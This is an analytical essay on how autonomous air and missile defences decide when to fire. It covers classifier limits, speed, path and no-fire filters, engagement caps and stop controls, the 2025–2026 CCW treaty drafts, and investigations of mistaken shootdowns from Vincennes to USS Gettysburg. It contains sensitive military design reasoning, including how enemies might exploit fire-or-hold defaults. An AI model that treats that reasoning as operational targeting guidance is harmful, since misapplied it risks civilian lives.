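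Some designs try to detect unfamiliar inputs directly. In *Physics-Informed Generative Augmentation for Open-Set UAV Classification via 5G Micro-Doppler*, Kulhandjian and Aslanyan (2026) simulated a radar that identifies drones by reflections from their spinning rotors. Their best classifier was 91% accurate on four familiar classes: two drone models, a fixed-wing aircraft and a bird. They then tested it on two drone types missing from its training, including a racing drone of a kind both sides have used as a weapon in Ukraine.

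The classifier scored 0.56 at detecting that the two drone types were new, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than guessing. In another trial, with only the racing drone left out of training, the score was 0.25, which means that the classifier usually rated the unfamiliar drone as more familiar than the ones it was trained on. Kulhandjian and Aslanyan put more emphasis on the method's ability to separate the two new types from each other. An intelligence analyst could use that afterwards, but a weapon first has to detect that a target is unfamiliar.

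So a designer should not rely on a confidence score alone to prevent a shot at a doubtful track. Some checks can run outside the learned classifier and use sensor measurements, such as a minimum number of seconds of tracking or a minimum number of pixels on the target. If fog or jamming degrades a sensor, the software can disregard high confidence scores based on that sensor's data and hold fire or refer the track to a human operator. These rules are crude and will cause some missed engagements, but people can inspect them and predict what they will do.

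### Steps between firing and doing nothing

Holding fire leaves several other options open. Some improve the estimate of p and others reduce the harm of a mistake, and the threshold rule helps explain why both kinds are useful.

| Step | What it offers | What limits it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep tracking | A longer record of speed, height and course | It may use up the time for a second shot |
| Warn | A chance for a pilot or a person on foot to respond | It does nothing against a missile, and silence proves little |
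| Ask a person | Flight schedules, radio calls and other crews' reports | Delay, and too few people during a raid |
| Jam | A way to stop some drones without a shot | Some drones need no outside signal, and jamming can disrupt civilian services |
| Choose a less harmful interceptor | Less blast and debris if the target is harmless | It may fail to stop a real threat |
| Abort in flight | More time to check after launch | It needs a working link, and the interceptor's debris still falls |

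A warning works best as a test of behaviour. If an aircraft turns away after a radio call, the crew can judge it much less likely to be attacking. An aircraft that keeps coming may be hostile, but its pilot may also be listening on another frequency. The software should therefore treat a response as strong evidence that the aircraft is not attacking, and silence as only weak evidence that it is.

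Jamming suits the small drone in the threshold table. At a 10% chance of a threat, the calculation favours shooting but the law probably does not. If the drone depends on a radio link or satellite navigation, jamming may make it land, hover or go home. Jamming is probably not an attack, because it involves no violence. But a drone that loses its signal may fall on someone, and a jammer near an airport can interfere with the navigation of the airliners the defender is trying to protect.

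A less harmful interceptor lowers Cw and therefore the cost threshold. A net or a small interceptor drone drops less dangerous debris on a town than a missile does. Trumbull, in Articles of War, suggests letting operators choose a smaller munition when civilians may be near the target. Using a less harmful weapon reduces the harm from a mistake but not its likelihood, so it doesn't change the legal minimum. It also does little for an airliner, which any effective interceptor would destroy.

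The ability to abort changes the decision more than the other steps do, because the crew can launch before deciding whether to strike. Suppose a missile takes 20 seconds to reach its target and the crew can destroy it in flight until the last 3 seconds. The crew can launch while the track is still doubtful and use another 17 seconds to identify it. If the track proves harmless, the crew destroys the missile, losing one interceptor and creating debris.

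The same choice between approval and veto applies to the interceptor, which can either destroy itself unless the crew confirms the strike or strike unless the crew aborts it. Requiring confirmation is easier to reconcile with distinction, since the crew commits to the strike only after identifying the target. But if sensors have already identified the target as a missile, there is little reason to let a jammed link prevent the strike, and the crew could set the interceptor before launch to strike unless they abort it.

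### When an enemy knows the default

An enemy who learns that a defence always holds fire under some condition has a reason to create that condition. An enemy can also exploit a weapon that always fires when the target is uncertain, by making it waste interceptors or hit something civilian. The ICRC lists deception and "spoofing" (feeding false signals to a sensor) among the reasons autonomous weapons are less reliable in war than in peace. The Department of Defense directive requires confidence that weapons will work against adversaries who adapt and take realistic countermeasures.

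An enemy could exploit a simple rule of holding fire when the target is uncertain. This is a serious objection to the rule, but it doesn't justify firing at every doubtful track. The defender can make the rule harder to exploit by relying on features that are hard to imitate and on sensors that an enemy must deceive in different ways. For example, a missile can't easily hide its speed and still arrive quickly. Commanders can also keep the exact cut-offs secret and change them, as long as they maintain the legal minimum. When one layer of the defence holds fire, it can pass the track to a person or another layer, so that the enemy gains only a delay.

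Signs of deception, such as sudden jamming or a transponder signal that does not match the track's movement, should also raise the estimate of p and bring the track to someone's attention. But neither is proof, because jamming also affects nearby civilian aircraft, and transponders can break.

Article 37 of the Protocol prohibits killing, injuring or capturing an adversary by feigning civilian status. Under Article 51(8), however, one side's violations do not release the other from its duties towards civilians. A defender whom the enemy has already deceived in this way must still judge the next apparent airliner on the evidence.

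The defender can also reduce what an enemy gains from exploiting the default. If sirens and shelters cut the expected deaths at the small post from five to one, Cm falls and the threshold for firing at a possible airliner rises from 0.97 to 0.993, as it did with a second layer of interceptors. Shelters are usually cheaper than interceptors and carry no risk of shooting down the wrong aircraft.

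## Limits on targets, area and duration, and ways to stop the weapon

A commander can avoid many doubtful decisions by limiting what the weapon may engage, where, for how long and how many times. The weapon does not fire at an object outside these limits, however high its classifier's confidence score. But each limit excludes some real threats, and an enemy who learns the limits will try to attack in ways that fall outside them.

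### Filters on speed and path

The simplest filter is a minimum speed. A gun that fires only at objects faster than 200 m/s will not fire at a helicopter, a light aircraft or a flock of birds, but it will also miss an attack drone flying at 50 m/s. A cruising airliner flies faster than 200 m/s, so the filter also needs a height limit. In much of the world's airspace, aircraft below about 3,000 m must keep to an indicated airspeed of 250 knots or less, which is a true airspeed of up to roughly 130 to 150 m/s, depending on height. Airliners therefore usually exceed 200 m/s only above 3,000 m. A gun that fires only at objects below 3,000 m and faster than 200 m/s would exclude nearly all civilian traffic, but it could still fire at a friendly fighter flying low and fast.

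That gun also can't engage a missile while it is still diving from a great height. The designer can add a second target profile for steep dives, which airliners wouldn't normally match because they descend at about three degrees. Unlike a further condition on the first profile, a second profile enlarges the set of things the weapon may shoot, so someone has to check separately what else might match it.

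A trajectory filter projects the track forward and allows fire only if the object will pass close to what the weapon defends. The predicted miss distance is the range multiplied by the sine of the angle between the object's heading and the line to the ship. A two-degree error in the measured heading shifts the prediction by about 175 m at 5 km and 700 m at 20 km. If the filter rejects everything predicted to miss by more than 300 m, it works well at 5 km but rejects many real missiles at 20 km. The designer can widen the filter at long range or wait for a better track, which leaves less time for a second shot. A filter that checks only for threats to the gun's own ship also gives no protection to a tanker the ship is escorting.

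### Where and when the weapon may fire

A no-fire sector stops the gun from firing in particular directions. If the sector protects a town on the shore, the designer must fix it to the ground, because a sector fixed to the hull swings away from the town when the ship turns. The sector must also allow for rounds that miss, which can fly several kilometres past the target. If the town fills 30 degrees of the horizon, the gun cannot fire in a twelfth of all directions, and an enemy with a map will attack from there. The captain can move the ship or ask another ship to cover the gap.

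Boundaries fixed to the ground depend on the weapon measuring its own position correctly. If an enemy broadcasts false satellite navigation signals that shift the measured position by 2 km, every boundary shifts by the same distance. The weapon should compare its satellite position with one from another source, such as inertial sensors, and hold fire near boundaries when the two disagree.

A civilian air corridor is a no-fire zone with a floor, a ceiling and often set hours. Airlines need to know where it is, so the enemy will know too and can send drones along it. A drone at 50 m/s takes 200 seconds to fly 10 km of corridor, and a battery that isn't allowed to fire during that time loses much of its reach. It is better to bar only automatic fire in the corridor and let a person approve shots. This works for slow drones but much less well for a cruise missile, which covers the same distance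 in about 40 seconds. An aircraft outside the corridor isn't necessarily hostile, since its pilot may have left to avoid a storm.

The active period determines how long the commander's judgement must stay valid. Suppose harmless aircraft that match the target profile appear at random, once every 1,000 hours on average. The chance of meeting at least one in t hours is 1 − e^(−t/1000), which is 0.8% for an eight-hour watch and 51% for 30 days. Ninety consecutive watches carry the same total risk as one 30-day period if the officer simply renews each time. Short periods reduce the risk only if someone uses each renewal to look for new information, such as a changed flight schedule. If the period could expire during an attack, the gun should warn the crew beforehand and then switch to approval mode rather than turn off.

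Commanders can also keep civilians out of the area with fences and guards on land, warnings to shipping, and closed airspace. This makes every other limit work better because fewer harmless people and objects are present that could match the target profile. However, guarding the fence takes soldiers, and the exclusion disrupts the lives of the people kept out. Civilians who enter the area anyway are still civilians under the law.

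### Engagement counts and changes to settings

A limit on the number of engagements makes the weapon stop after, say, five targets until a person renews its authorisation. This caps the damage from a repeated error, such as a fault that makes every returning friendly drone look hostile. According to the United Nations transcript of the CCW experts' debate on 1 September 2026, Norway called such a limit "a very practical way" to keep results in line with the commander's intent.

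A limit on the number of targets weakens the defence most in a raid. A limit of five would leave fifteen of twenty drones unopposed unless somebody renewed the authorisation in time. The designer can reduce this risk by letting the operator renew early, and by counting targets rather than shots, so that a second interceptor fired at the same missile doesn't count towards the limit. The commander could also set no limit for missiles and a low one for drones, which are easier to confuse with something harmless.

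These limits offer little protection if the weapon can relax them by itself. The safest arrangement lets the software tighten a limit, for example by holding fire on slow tracks in fog, but allows only a person to loosen one. This makes the defence slower to adapt. If the enemy starts using a drone that flies just below the minimum speed, the gun will not fire at it until someone lowers the setting.

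States at the CCW talks disagreed about how strict this rule should be. Israel objected to requiring a person for every such change, because an update may stay within legal and technical limits that people set beforehand. Belgium wanted the text to specify a human operating the system, because otherwise an employee of the manufacturer might approve a change that the weapon proposed.

The drafts restricted only large changes, first "significant" ones and later "material" ones. If the weapon learns during use, small changes could add up to a large one without being restricted. Suppose it lowers its minimum target speed by 3% after each of ten engagements. No single change looks material, but the limit falls from 200 m/s to about 147 m/s, which is within the speed range of a descending airliner. The weapon should therefore measure every change from the setting that a person last approved.

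### Judging every shot in advance

Together, the limits can let a commander judge shots in advance. The commander lists every kind of object that might enter the area during the active period, identifies which would pass the filters, and decides whether shooting each of those would be lawful, given what lies underneath and behind it. On the open sea, the list might contain enemy missiles, airliners and two friendly jets. The height and speed filters exclude the airliners, and the commander uses the jets' flight plan to determine when to disarm the gun. Only missiles remain, so the commander can make one judgement that covers every shot without knowing when missiles will come or how many there will be.

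Limits on targets, area and duration can make the ICRC's demanding reading of the law workable. Under that reading, users must assess all possible strikes when they activate the weapon. On 1 September the ICRC told the experts that the law requires people to control the weapon's effects in a specific attack, which means being able to "anticipate, direct and limit" them. It said the law does not necessarily require direct human control over the weapon itself.

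The method fails in a busy strait because the filters can't separate attack boats from civilian vessels. Suppose a warship wants its gun to engage small attack boats automatically. Some passenger ferries travel at 35 to 40 knots, as fast as many attack boats, and shipping lanes may be only a few kilometres wide, so neither speed nor distance identifies an attacker. The commander's list of things the gun might shoot would therefore include ferries and pilot boats. Approval mode adds little risk to the ship here, since a boat at 40 knots first seen 4 km away takes more than three minutes to arrive.

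The same gun can stay in automatic mode against missiles, but its rounds could hit ships behind them, so the software has to keep a no-fire zone around each ship as it moves. A ship 3 km away with a safety radius of 500 m blocks about 19 degrees. Twelve such ships spread around the gun, with no overlap between their zones, block about 230 degrees, or nearly two-thirds of all directions.

In a city, a weapon's targets may be easy to identify even though its effects are not foreseeable. A tank's protection system fires only at rockets and grenades, which are always lawful targets, but its fragments can hit anyone standing beside the tank. A commander who switches it on at eight o'clock can't know who will be in which street at ten. The risk is lower if the system ignores rockets that will miss and is blocked from firing toward the side where the tank's own infantry is walking. The commander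 can also switch it on only where attack is likely and the streets are mostly empty. The commander still has to judge the expected harm over a whole route, and that judgement is much less precise than the one made at sea.

To judge an attack in advance, people also need a weapon that behaves predictably within its limits. In the United Nations transcript of 2 September, Australia argued that a system must be predictable and explainable enough to inform human judgement. Ukraine thought this was common sense, since any responsible user wants a reliable weapon. Britain noted that "predictable" and "explainable" are technical terms with no distinct legal meaning, but was willing to keep them with the qualifier "sufficiently". Designers need that qualifier too, because no weapon is perfectly predictable in battle.

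### Stopping the weapon

Deactivation prevents new engagements, while an abort ends one that has already begun. The CCW's amended protocol on landmines defines three ways a munition can automatically stop being dangerous. **Self-destruction** destroys the munition. **Self-neutralisation** leaves it intact but inoperable. **Self-deactivation** makes it inoperable because an essential component, such as a battery, runs out. A Hague Convention of 1907 already required drifting naval mines to become harmless within an hour of leaving their users' control.

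It is useful to measure a deactivation control by how many engagements happen before it takes effect, as well as by its speed in seconds. Suppose a supervisor needs 15 seconds to realise that the gun is shooting at the wrong targets and 2 seconds to press the button. If the gun engages a new target every 5 seconds, it will start three more engagements before it stops. A limit on the number of engagements can stop the gun before anyone notices the mistake.

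The stop control should cut the firing circuit directly, so that it still works if the software has failed. It should also be able to stop fire against one class of target or in one sector at a time, so that an officer who sees the gun firing at friendly drones can stop it without switching off the defence against missiles. A remote launcher needs a way to confirm that a stop order is genuine, or the enemy could disable it with false ones. China pointed out that some small weapons already deactivate automatically when they lose their connection, but an enemy could also disable these by jamming the connection.

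At the September talks, delegates argued about how long people must be able to intervene. Ireland proposed that people keep the capacity to give effect to their judgement "throughout the operation of the system". Singapore replied that in air defence, where threats arrive within seconds, a human probably could not intervene meaningfully. Finland added that every weapon has a point of no return. Norway read the Irish wording more narrowly, to mean that if the law requires a judgement at a certain time, people must be able to apply it to the weapon at that time.

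Norway's reading is workable for defensive weapons. Nobody can judge a single shot at a grenade in 0.4 seconds, but between shots the crew can see that the street has filled with people and switch the system off. Finland also argued that an autonomous weapon's software can abort an attack after people no longer can. This helps if the target's behavior changes, for example when an aircraft turns away, but much less if the software has misidentified an airliner, because the sensors that caused the mistake will probably cause it again.

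An operator cannot stop a bullet once it has been fired. A Phalanx fires about 75 rounds a second, so an operator who takes one second to stop a burst lets it fire about 75 more. The ship's version uses solid metal rounds, which are better at breaking up a heavy missile but stay dangerous until they land, usually in the water. The land-based version fires explosive shells that destroy themselves in the air if they miss. Even so, if the gun fired 300 shells and 2% failed to self-destruct, six live shells would land on the ground below, along with fragments of the rest.

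A crew that aborts an interceptor missile over a city can make it blow itself up, which scatters fragments, or disarm its warhead and let it fall in one piece. The fragments endanger more people, but the whole missile hits harder and someone has to dispose of the warhead. If there is time, it is best to steer the missile to empty ground first. An interceptor drone can fly home, unless its battery is low or the crew fears that the enemy will capture it.

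The United States proposed language borrowed from the landmine protocol, calling for feasible measures to deactivate a weapon "when it no longer serves the military purpose for which it was activated". This would cover a forgotten mine, but not a gun that fires at a passing airliner while defending a ship, because the gun is still serving its purpose. A second American proposal covers that case by calling for feasible measures to redirect, suspend or cancel an engagement, so a designer would need both kinds of measures.

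### From the December 2025 text to paragraph 36

The CCW's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems developed its measures in a "rolling text" that its chair revised repeatedly. The version of 18 December 2025 listed five ways in which states "should" ensure human judgement and control. This list became paragraph 36 of the July 2026 draft, then paragraph 38 in the chair's suggestions for the September session and paragraph 37 in the draft of 3 September. By 4 September delegates were again calling it paragraph 36.

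| Measure | December 2025 text | Drafts of July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Types of targets, duration and area | States should ensure that users can control effects, including by limiting these | Kept, as things users "can" limit |
| Number of engagements | Listed with the other limits | Still listed in July, deleted in the chair's September suggestions |
| Changes to mission settings | The system cannot change them significantly without human intervention, including through real-time learning | A person must make or authorise any substantial change, later any "material" change |
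| Stopping | Timely deactivation, a built-in mechanism such as self-destruction, or both | Timely deactivation or neutralisation |
| A defined perimeter and only "military objects" | Listed as a fifth measure | The separate measure is gone |

The ICRC, Norway, Nigeria and others asked the chair to restore the reference to the number of engagements, while Denmark welcomed its removal. Norway accepted that the broader phrase "scale of operation" already covered it but wanted more concrete guidance. The broader phrase is easier for the commander of a battery facing a raid, who can adjust the scale without naming a number in advance.

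Delegates also disagreed about whether the list was binding. Israel and Australia regarded the measures as tools that may help in some circumstances, while Bangladesh wanted clear obligations. The ICRC thought all the measures should apply to every autonomous weapon, and noted that they specify no maximum area or time. It also pointed out that the word "can" requires only that users be able to impose a limit. The United States considered "can" too weak and favored stricter wording than the chair's, since being able to limit harm is not enough to satisfy existing law.

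On the last day, American and Russian diplomats worked behind closed doors for almost 15 hours on the final changes to the text, according to IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), which relays a Washington Post investigation. The adopted report affirms that compliance with the law requires human control and judgement, according to Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026). But it no longer refers to ethical considerations, to design and development, or to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Because the text changed so late, a designer who wants to follow paragraph 36 should take the exact wording from the final report, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3, which UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists separately from the drafts.

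For a defensive weapon, the loss of predictability and reliability matters most, because a commander who can't predict the weapon can't judge its shots in advance. The loss may be smaller than it looks, because the December text and the July draft also prohibited using a weapon whose effects users cannot anticipate and limit as the law requires, and a weapon must be fairly predictable to meet that test.

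IANS also reports that a provision requiring humans to review AI-identified targets before an attack was removed. This may be a loose description of a sentence in the December text about humans assessing legal obligations. A duty to review every target would have been impossible to meet with a close-in gun, but reasonable for a counter-drone battery with three minutes to spare.

### Military targets, people and self-protection

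The fifth measure in the December text would have restricted autonomous weapons to "military objects". The July draft dropped it, and neither Human Rights Watch nor IANS reports that the experts put it back. The ICRC treats the phrase as meaning military objectives by nature, but it could also mean any object that is a lawful target, which would have added little to existing law. Either reading would arguably have ruled out automatic fire at people, since soldiers aren't objects.

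In its August 2026 working paper, the ICRC proposed two additions that would remove the ambiguity. One would restrict the use of autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature". The other would prohibit those designed or used to be triggered by people, including any whose target profile represents a person. The ICRC justifies this prohibition partly by the difficulty of recognising surrender and wounds. It also warns that police might use such weapons, although human rights law generally allows police to use force only as a last resort, and that armed groups and criminals might acquire and misuse them.

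The prohibition would rule out automatic sentry guns but not missile defence. Because paragraph 25 depends on what a weapon can do, the prohibition would also cover a sentry gun whose owner never uses its automatic mode, so the manufacturer would have to remove the mode. This would weaken the defence only a little, because people on foot usually approach slowly enough for a guard to approve each shot. The prohibition is harder to justify for an outpost facing a mass assault at night, where several guards might have to approve shots faster than they can look at the targets.

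Restricting targets to military objectives by nature would weaken defences more. Missiles, rockets and purpose-built attack drones would still qualify, but a commercial quadcopter probably would not, at least until someone fitted it with a warhead. Even then, radar could not distinguish it from an unarmed one. A base could no longer use automatic fire against a swarm of cheap drones unless its sensors could recognise the weapons they carried. A treaty could address this problem by permitting automatic fire at small uncrewed aircraft inside closed airspace, where a harmless drone is unlikely to be present and a mistake would usually destroy only property.

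Just before the report's adoption, Turkey said that paragraph 36(d) leaves room for autonomous functions, such as self-protection and navigation, as long as they stay within settings that a person authorised beforehand (United Nations transcript, 4 September). It also said that the phrase "control and human judgment" creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control. The chair agreed to record the statement, which expresses Turkey's understanding and doesn't bind anyone else. No delegation answered it at that meeting.

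Turkey's reading fits the drafts, which restricted changes to the weapon's settings, not what it does within them. It still allows a ship's gun to operate in automatic mode, provided a person chose the settings. The difficulty is how broadly a commander may describe self-protection. Someone can assess a limit such as "fire at missiles heading for this ship until midnight", but "protect yourself" is too vague to assess. Self-protection also covers an uncrewed boat defending itself. Losing the boat would kill nobody on board, so firing at a possible airliner or ferry calls for far more caution than it would on a crewed warship.

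### The Review Conference and the case for new law

In November 2026 the CCW's Seventh Review Conference had to decide what to do with the experts' work. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an account sympathetic to a treaty. On the last night, the draft text still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both terms, and they were removed. On 21 November the conference decided to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

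States left open whether it will become a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. They need consensus, so any one of them can block a protocol. Jurist reports that Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward". The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate.

In September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the convention's 128 parties. By November, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states, though that figure includes some that are only open to the idea.

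Supporters argue that existing law was not written for automated targeting. It requires commanders to verify targets and limit harm but does not specify how large an area or how long a period they may leave to a machine. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, Austria warned in September that many national interpretations could undermine the law. The ICRC adds that the general measures reflect what armed forces already do with existing autonomous weapons. If so, making them binding would require little change from careful forces while putting pressure on careless ones.

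Russia argued at the same meeting that international humanitarian law already applies fully, and that it saw no convincing argument for preventive restrictions. It said autonomous weapons could reduce harm in war, and that each state should choose its own forms of human control. The United States favoured voluntary norms over immediate treaty prohibitions. It accepts that the law always requires a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects and measures to limit civilian harm. But it argued in the September debate that aborting an engagement or intervening in the weapon's operation may not always be feasible.

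The American point about feasibility is right for gun rounds and 0.4-second engagements, and a rule requiring an abort in every case would outlaw useful defences. But this is a reason to draft binding rules carefully rather than to reject them. The landmine protocol is binding, and it uses the word "feasible" while also setting numerical limits. At least 90% of scatterable anti-personnel mines must destroy themselves within 30 days, and no more than one in a thousand may still work after 120 days. Russia's claim that autonomous weapons can reduce harm is plausible for interceptors over a city, but the measures in paragraph 36 would leave those interceptors in use.

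Supporters may also expect too much from the general measures. A commander could authorise a weapon for a whole sea and six months and still claim to have limited its area and duration. A binding rule without numbers would mainly force someone to write the limits down, though a legal reviewer could then check them. The ICRC's two additions would change much more about what designers may build. For defensive use, the ban on weapons triggered by people has the stronger case, because sensors are worst at judging people and most defences would lose little. States that face daily drone attacks are unlikely to accept the restriction to military objectives by nature until it addresses small drones.

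## Mistaken engagements and what operators can be relied on to do

Limits, veto windows and stop controls depend on a person noticing a mistake and acting on it in time. In most of the well-documented mistaken shootings, an operator was at the console and gave the order to fire.

### USS Vincennes and Iran Air flight 655

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS Vincennes fired two missiles at an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf and killed all 290 people on board. The ship had the Aegis system, but its captain, Will Rogers, decided to fire, so this was a shot in approval mode. The ship's computers recorded the sensor data, so investigators could compare it with the crew's memories. The US Department of Defense's *Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) contains their findings and comments from two senior officers who reviewed them.

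Just over seven minutes passed between the first detection of the aircraft and the decision to fire. Rogers heard about it about four minutes before he decided, while he was also fighting Iranian gunboats with one of his guns out of action. Once the aircraft came within ten miles, he had less than a minute to decide.

The crew first misidentified the aircraft. An operator interrogated its transponder and received a military code that the Navy associated with Iranian F-14 fighters. The airliner was transmitting only the code that air traffic controllers use. The ship's equipment received replies from a set distance, which the operator had to adjust by hand as the aircraft moved. It had probably picked up the military code from an aircraft still on the ground at Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civil and military flights. The code appeared only once, but the F-14 label stayed on the track.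 Only one officer suggested that the aircraft might be a commercial flight.

The crew then got the airliner's altitude wrong. It climbed throughout and was above 13,000 feet when Rogers fired. A petty officer repeatedly reported, eventually shouting, that it was descending towards the ship and gaining speed, although his own screen showed it climbing. Navy medical experts suggested that this was "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are sure of what is happening reject data that do not fit. Rogers's main adviser on air defence had the correct altitude on his console but passed on the petty officer's report without looking. The large display that Rogers relied on could not show altitude in real time.

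Rogers's adviser wanted to fire at 20 miles, but Rogers held off because the ship had detected no fighter radar. Approval mode is meant to provide this kind of check, which in this case delayed the shot by about three minutes.

The reviewing officers disagreed about how much the altitude error mattered. General George Crist, who led US Central Command (CENTCOM), thought the last report of a rapid descent may have been pivotal. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, doubted that any single item would have changed the decision. He argued that an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still have attacked and that an attacker might hide in a civilian air corridor or send a civilian code.

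Crowe is right about each clue taken alone, but together the steady climb, civilian code, position inside the corridor and absence of fighter radar pointed to an airliner. The crew of a nearby frigate, USS Sides, saw the same aircraft and judged it non-hostile seconds before the launch, according to the Iran Chamber Society's *Shooting Down Iran Air Flight 655*. The duty to verify a target covers every feasible check, and checking the altitude reading was feasible even with a minute left.

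When the Vincennes shot down an airliner, its sensor data were accurate, but the crew believed each other instead of the screen. Teaching that crew to be more sceptical of the computer would therefore not have saved the airliner, although people often cite the case as an example of excessive trust in machines.

### Two Patriot shootings in Iraq

Over-trust in software is more evident in the 2003 Iraq war. Before dawn on 23 March, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado descending towards its base, killing both airmen. The battery's software had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew interrogated the track, got no reply and fired in self-defence. They had about a minute to decide and broke no rule of engagement, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to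 Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

The British board of inquiry found several causes. The target profile covered anti-radiation missiles worldwide, not just those Iraq was known to have, and was broad enough to include a jet coming in to land. The Tornado's encrypted transponder had failed, probably because of a power loss that triggered no cockpit warning. The battery could have tried an unencrypted code that every coalition aircraft used, but nobody had loaded it. The battery's own communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the air.

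The board also thought that the software would probably have reclassified the jet if the crew had waited, because the jet's flight path was changing. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system", and an operator who follows that training adds very little to the automatic mode.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the software had reported a false ballistic missile track. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, explains in *Army of None* (2018) that the unit's commanders ordered the launchers to be made ready while the battery was in automatic mode. The battery immediately fired at the false track, although nobody had decided to fire.

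The US Army Research Laboratory calculated that 18% of Patriot engagements in the war hit friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles. Adding the two friendly aircraft gives two mistakes in eleven engagements, which fits the 18% figure. None of the nine missiles did any damage, and the board called the missile defence a substantial success.

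The board also criticised how crews used the system. Their procedures were largely automatic, as a heavy missile attack would require, but over 30 days the coalition flew about 41,000 sorties while Patriot engaged nine missiles. The board recommended more operator control. This would have weakened the defence little in 2003, because attacks were far too infrequent to prevent crews from deciding on each engagement individually. It would weaken the defence more in the conflicts the board expected next, in which missiles and aircraft would attack together.

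Training had also contributed. In a briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army admitted that Patriot officers had concentrated on ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some of the skills they needed to track aircraft had atrophied.

### Ukraine International flight 752

On 8 January 2020, a few hours after Iran fired missiles at American forces in Iraq, an Iranian air defence unit shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just left Tehran, killing all 176 people on board. Air defence crews were expecting an American counterattack, but the authorities had kept the airport open.

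According to the final report by Iran's civil aviation authority, published in March 2021, the unit had moved its Tor launcher, a vehicle-mounted short-range missile system, and had not realigned it properly with north. Every bearing on its display was therefore wrong by 107 degrees, and an airliner to the south-east appeared to the south-west. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. His orders were to hold fire if he could not reach the centre, but he fired anyway, and fired again about half a minute later.

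An Iranian commander said at the time that the operator had ten seconds to decide. That may explain the first missile, but it explains the second less well. The authority also belongs to the state whose forces fired. A Canadian government forensic team, working without most of the Iranian evidence, agreed that the operator had probably acted on his own, but put much of the blame on the officials above him.

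The rule the operator broke was a good fail-safe default, but it existed only as an instruction. A launcher that locks when its link fails would have enforced the rule, but an enemy could then disable the defence by jamming the link, a serious drawback around a capital city that expects an attack. Closing the airport would have protected the passengers without weakening the defence.

### USS Gettysburg

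Early on 22 December 2024, the cruiser USS Gettysburg fired two missiles at American F/A-18 jets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea. One missile hit its target after the crew had ejected, and the other passed a plane's length or two behind the second jet. The ship's crew had targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

Houthi forces in Yemen had been attacking with drones and missiles that night, and the Gettysburg's captain mistook the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes from the Navy's investigation. The ship's friend-or-foe equipment had failed, and the sailors on watch did not know it. Link 16, the data network that shares the positions of friendly aircraft, had been dropping out. The crew had also reduced the ship's radar coverage so that a helicopter could land, and the carrier's airborne radar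 plane was having radar problems too.

People on the Gettysburg also thought that every friendly aircraft had landed, and somebody had labelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) quotes the investigators, who described the crew's faith in its equipment as "expectation and false belief". A crew that believes its transponder equipment works and its own aircraft have all landed will see an unknown object flying towards the carrier as a missile.

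The effort to stop the shooting also failed. The carrier group's legal officer noticed friendly tracks where the screen had shown a missile, and a voice on the radio said "Stop shooting at us", but the officer in charge of the watch gave no order to cease fire for almost five minutes. A quick order might not have saved either jet, since the ship fired both missiles within about a minute, but it would have protected any aircraft that came next.

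The investigators concluded that the captain's decision was wrong on the information available to him, and "neither responsible nor prudent". They also blamed the Gettysburg's lack of practice with the carrier group whose air defence it was directing. The ship had spent only seven of the 45 days before the shooting with the group.

### Accidents with automatic guns

Some accidents with guns left people little or no chance to intervene. In February 1991 an Iraqi missile approached the battleship USS Missouri, which launched chaff, a cloud of metal strips that confuses radar. The Phalanx gun on a nearby frigate, USS Jarrett, was in automatic mode and fired at the chaff. Several rounds hit the Missouri, but nobody died. A British destroyer shot down the missile. The Jarrett's gun needed a no-fire sector that moved with the battleship.

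In June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri was practising with its Phalanx in the Pacific, about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii, when it shot down the American aircraft towing the target. Both airmen ejected and survived. Investigators found that an officer had given the order to fire before the aircraft was clear. No enemy was present and he could safely have waited, so time pressure did not cause the accident.

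The worst of the three happened on a South African training range in October 2007, when a twin-barrelled 35 mm anti-aircraft gun swung round while firing and killed nine soldiers. The army's inquiry attributed the accident to a small pin that had sheared in the gun's mechanism, although early press reports had blamed software. Solid stops on the mounting would have kept the barrels pointing away from the soldiers, whereas an approval step can't help once a gun is firing and turning by itself.

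### The 2026 Gulf fighting

The war with Iran has produced several more suspected mistakes, but investigators have published much less about them. The public record is mostly official statements and press reports. On the night of 1 March 2026, American time, three US F-15E jets went down over Kuwait, and all six crew members survived. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Unnamed sources in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* suspected a Kuwaiti fighter instead. If they are right, a pilot fired on the jets, and the case has little to do with automated defences.

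The same is probably true of the American F-16 that went down near the Strait of Hormuz on 4 December. A preliminary assessment attributes the loss to "incorrect targeting" by another American aircraft (Pitas and Lang, 2026, *Another American aircraft brought down US F-16 jet near Strait of Hormuz*). The pilot survived. The military has not yet released its complete findings (Abraham, 2026, *Iran war*).

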